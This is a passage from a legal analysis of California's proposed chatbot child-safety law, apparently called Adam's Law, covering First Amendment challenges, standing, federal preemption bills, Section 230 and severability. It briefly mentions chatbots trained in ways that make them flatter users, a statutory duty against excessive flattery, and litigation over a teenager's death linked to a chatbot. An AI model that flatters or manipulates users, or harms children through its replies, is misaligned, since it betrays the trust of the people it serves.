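The same Ninth Circuit judges ruled again in March 2026, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The assessments were not at issue in that appeal and remain blocked, more than three years after the first injunction. The judges lifted the injunction against the act as a whole and against its age estimation rule because NetChoice had not shown the full range of companies and activities that the law covers. They kept the block on the act's limits on data use and manipulative design because they found those limits too vague. The law firm Holland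 & Knight (2026) expected that the act might stay unenforceable for some time if NetChoice renewed its challenge in the lower court.

### The content reports in X Corp. v. Bonta

AB 587, a 2022 California law, required social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderate content. They had to state whether their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how many posts they had flagged in each category.

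A federal judge in California refused to block the category reports, relying on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that makes it fairly easy for a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements and required a company to describe its views on contentious subjects in the state's terms. They therefore faced strict scrutiny and probably failed it. California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions requiring them.

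The ruling has two limits that matter for Adam's Law. The judges did not decide whether a state may require a company to publish its terms of service and describe in general how it enforces them, and another court might apply the easier test. Goldman (2024) observes in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the Supreme Court has increasingly signaled it will treat all compelled corporate speech as commercial.

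### Whether the rulings reach risk assessments

The table compares the two blocked duties with the duties in Adam's Law that most resemble them.

| Duty | What the company must write about | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design Code impact assessment | Whether content, contacts or features could harm children | Attorney general, on request | Blocked |
| AB 587 category report | How it defines and handles hate speech, disinformation and similar content | Attorney general and the public | Not enforced |
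| Adam's Law risk assessment | Four kinds of harm from a child's use of its chatbot | Auditor, if an audit is due | Apparently unchallenged |
| Adam's Law audit summaries | What the auditor found | Attorney general and the public | Apparently unchallenged |
| Adam's Law child safety policy | How it prevents covered harms and complies with the protections for children | The public | Apparently unchallenged |

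Operators have a serious argument that the risk assessment repeats the Design Code's mistake. The operator of Marlow, the invented chatbot from the earlier examples, has to decide which of Marlow's replies could harm a teenager, record its conclusions and change those replies. People disagree about which replies are harmful, as did the parents who graded chatbot answers for Krishna-Kumar and colleagues. An operator could argue that the state is again making companies take a position on a disputed question and suppress speech based on it.

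Keeping the assessment private gives the state only limited help in court. When California argued in 2024 that the Design Code's assessments were confidential, the judges replied that companies still had to write them. Goldman (2024) emphasizes in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* that the attorney general could get those assessments on request. Under Adam's Law, by contrast, an operator never has to file its assessment, though some of the contents will reach the attorney general through the audit summary.

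California's best argument is that Adam's Law addresses injuries caused by a company's own product, whereas the Design Code addressed children's exposure to disfavored material. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the Design Code, reads the 2024 ruling this narrowly in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024). The judges indicated that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. If a child falls ill after following a chatbot's medical advice, the illness is a harm regardless of anyone's opinion of the advice. Federal law already requires food companies to write hazard analyses, and few people regard these as compelled opinions.

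Privacy World's *The Future of the CA Age Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026) reads the ruling as having implications for privacy assessments and risk reports in general. That reading would threaten the whole assessment duty. The narrower reading fits the judges' reasoning better, and under it most of the duty should survive. The part on emotional harm is the most vulnerable to challenge, because that harm comes from the effect of words on the child who reads them. Even there, the state could argue that the duty covers only severe and foreseeable harm.

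### Whether the rulings reach audits

Hiring an auditor and giving it access to records are conduct, not speech. The auditor writes the report, so the operator's compelled speech is mostly in the summaries. The operator would argue, as X did, that a summary is not an advertisement and that no company would choose to publish one. It might also disagree with what it has to repeat. For example, if the auditor concluded that Marlow's measures against flattery were unreasonable, the operator would have to publish that judgment on its own website.

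The state would answer that an operator only has to report a fact, namely what its auditor found about a product parents are considering for their children. The operator chooses the wording and can add that it disagrees. The public summary is also easier to defend in court because the state dictates little of its content.

The child safety policy is closer to the reports that X successfully challenged. An operator must publicly describe its measures against 14 kinds of behavior that the state chose. Most of these, such as encouraging disordered eating, are far less politically contentious than hate speech or disinformation. Claims of consciousness are an exception. An operator must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from claiming to be conscious but may let it deny being conscious, so a challenger could argue that California has taken sides in a philosophical dispute.

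### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

All of these arguments are stronger for operators if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, which is unsettled. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, hearing the Florida lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that Character.AI's output is speech. She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

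The best case for First Amendment protection starts with the fact that a 16-year-old who asks a chatbot about depression receives words and ideas, as from a book. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Developers also deliberately shape what their chatbots say. Some write long documents about the values a model should express and train it to follow them, which looks a lot like editing.

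However, nobody at the company chooses or even sees a particular reply before the child reads it. The nearest Ninth Circuit ruling concerns SB 976, a California law that restricts personalized social media feeds for minors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*, the court held that NetChoice had failed to show that such feeds are expressive. A feed that only reacts to a user's behavior may carry no message from the company. California could say the same of a chatbot whose training made it flatter whoever is using it, but the comparison is limited because a feed arranges other people's posts while a chatbot produces sentences.

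Even full protection would not defeat every duty. Limits on session length and push notifications, for example, apply whatever the chatbot says.

### Who could sue, and over what

A challenge would probably come before July 1, 2027, when the risk assessment requirement takes effect for operators that admit children. NetChoice might lack standing to bring some of the claims. Courthouse News reports that the Ninth Circuit found NetChoice lacked standing to challenge SB 976's feed provisions on its members' behalf. Google and YouTube then sued in their own names.

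Few companies are in a position to challenge the audit requirement. Those below the revenue threshold don't need an audit until 2032, so a court might find their suits premature. Among the large companies that allow teenage users, OpenAI publicly backed the final bill and would find it embarrassing to sue over it. Google and Meta are more plausible challengers.

A company could also challenge individual duties as too vague, an argument that succeeded against parts of the Design Code in 2026. Adam's Law has a tighter rule on manipulative design than the Design Code because it defines the term and applies the ban only to the safety features and controls. The duty on "excessive praise or flattery" is easier to challenge. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026), who filed a brief for Common Sense Media in support of the Design Code, is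 optimistic about such laws after the court's recent rulings.

### The president and the Justice Department

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a national policy on AI and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the department would have to persuade a court that the statute violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

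The order also asked for a proposal to Congress that would override state AI laws but spare child safety protections. This exemption does not bind the task force, but it would make a suit over Adam's Law politically awkward. In April 2026 the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law denied people equal protection. That argument has little bearing on Adam's Law, which counts discrimination as a covered harm only if state or federal law already forbids it.

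State legislatures have continued to regulate AI despite the threat of lawsuits. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that such regulation was increasing.

### Bills in Congress

Congress is the greater threat to Adam's Law because a federal statute could override it outright. None of the main proposals appears to have passed by early December 2026, and their effects on the law would vary widely.

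A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would block some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would apply to laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Adam's Law would have a good chance of surviving because it targets companies that offer chatbots to users, many of which develop no models. Illinois's audit law, which applies to frontier developers, would be much more likely to be blocked. If a court applied the draft to Adam's Law and the three years began in January 2027, California could not enforce the first audit deadline until 2030.

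The White House offered a broader trade in June 2026. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass several federal ones, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification. The trade could leave children who use chatbots worse off, because the audits in the 2025 version of the Kids Online Safety Act would probably not cover stand-alone chatbots.

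Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Whether it overrode Adam's Law would depend on how broadly the final text defined an AI law and whether it exempted child safety.

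A children's bill could preempt Adam's Law as easily as an AI bill could, if it set federal rules for chatbots and barred states from adding to them. The House passed an online safety package, the KIDS Act, in June, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. The GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors could make the audit duty moot without preempting it, because operators that complied would no longer admit children.

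### Existing federal law

Companies might also argue that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrides Adam's Law. Section 230 protects websites from liability for material that other people provide. X made this argument against AB 587, but the Ninth Circuit did not need to decide it. Section 230 is a poor fit for chatbots because the operator's own system produces the replies. An operator that also claimed its chatbot's replies as its own protected speech would have trouble arguing that somebody else provided them.

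Under section 21818 of Adam's Law, nothing in the chapter requires an operator to violate federal law. This would help an operator if Congress prohibited something that California requires, but it would be of little help if Congress only barred states from regulating chatbots, because an operator could still legally hire a child safety auditor.

### What the severability clause would save

Under Section 4 of SB 1119, if a court strikes down one provision, the others stay in force as long as they can work without it. The table gives the likely results, based on the final text on GovBuddy.

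| If a court blocked | It would also end | These would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The risk assessment | The duty to reduce the risks it identifies, and extra audits before riskier updates | Audits every two years and the protections for children |
| The measures against 14 behaviors | The audit of those measures, and families' right to sue over them | Assessments, the crisis protocol, time limits and audits of both |
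| The public audit summary | Nothing else | The audit and the attorney general's summary |
| The whole audit section | Both summaries | Assessments and the protections for children |

Losing the risk assessment requirement would weaken the audits more than the table suggests. Audits would still take place every two years, but auditors might have far fewer test results to review, because no other part of the law expressly requires operators to document their evaluations before a release.

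A severability clause does not completely bind a court, because judges also ask whether the legislature would have passed the remaining provisions on their own. That question can take a long time to resolve. In the Design Code litigation, the district court twice blocked the entire act, partly because it thought the valid provisions could not stand without the invalid ones, and the Ninth Circuit sent the severability question back to it both times.

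The bill deletes SB 243's rules for known minors in a section separate from the new chapter. If a court blocked the whole chapter, the severability clause, read literally, would keep the deletion in force, leaving children with neither the old rules nor the new ones. A court could avoid this by finding that the legislature would not have deleted the old rules without a replacement.
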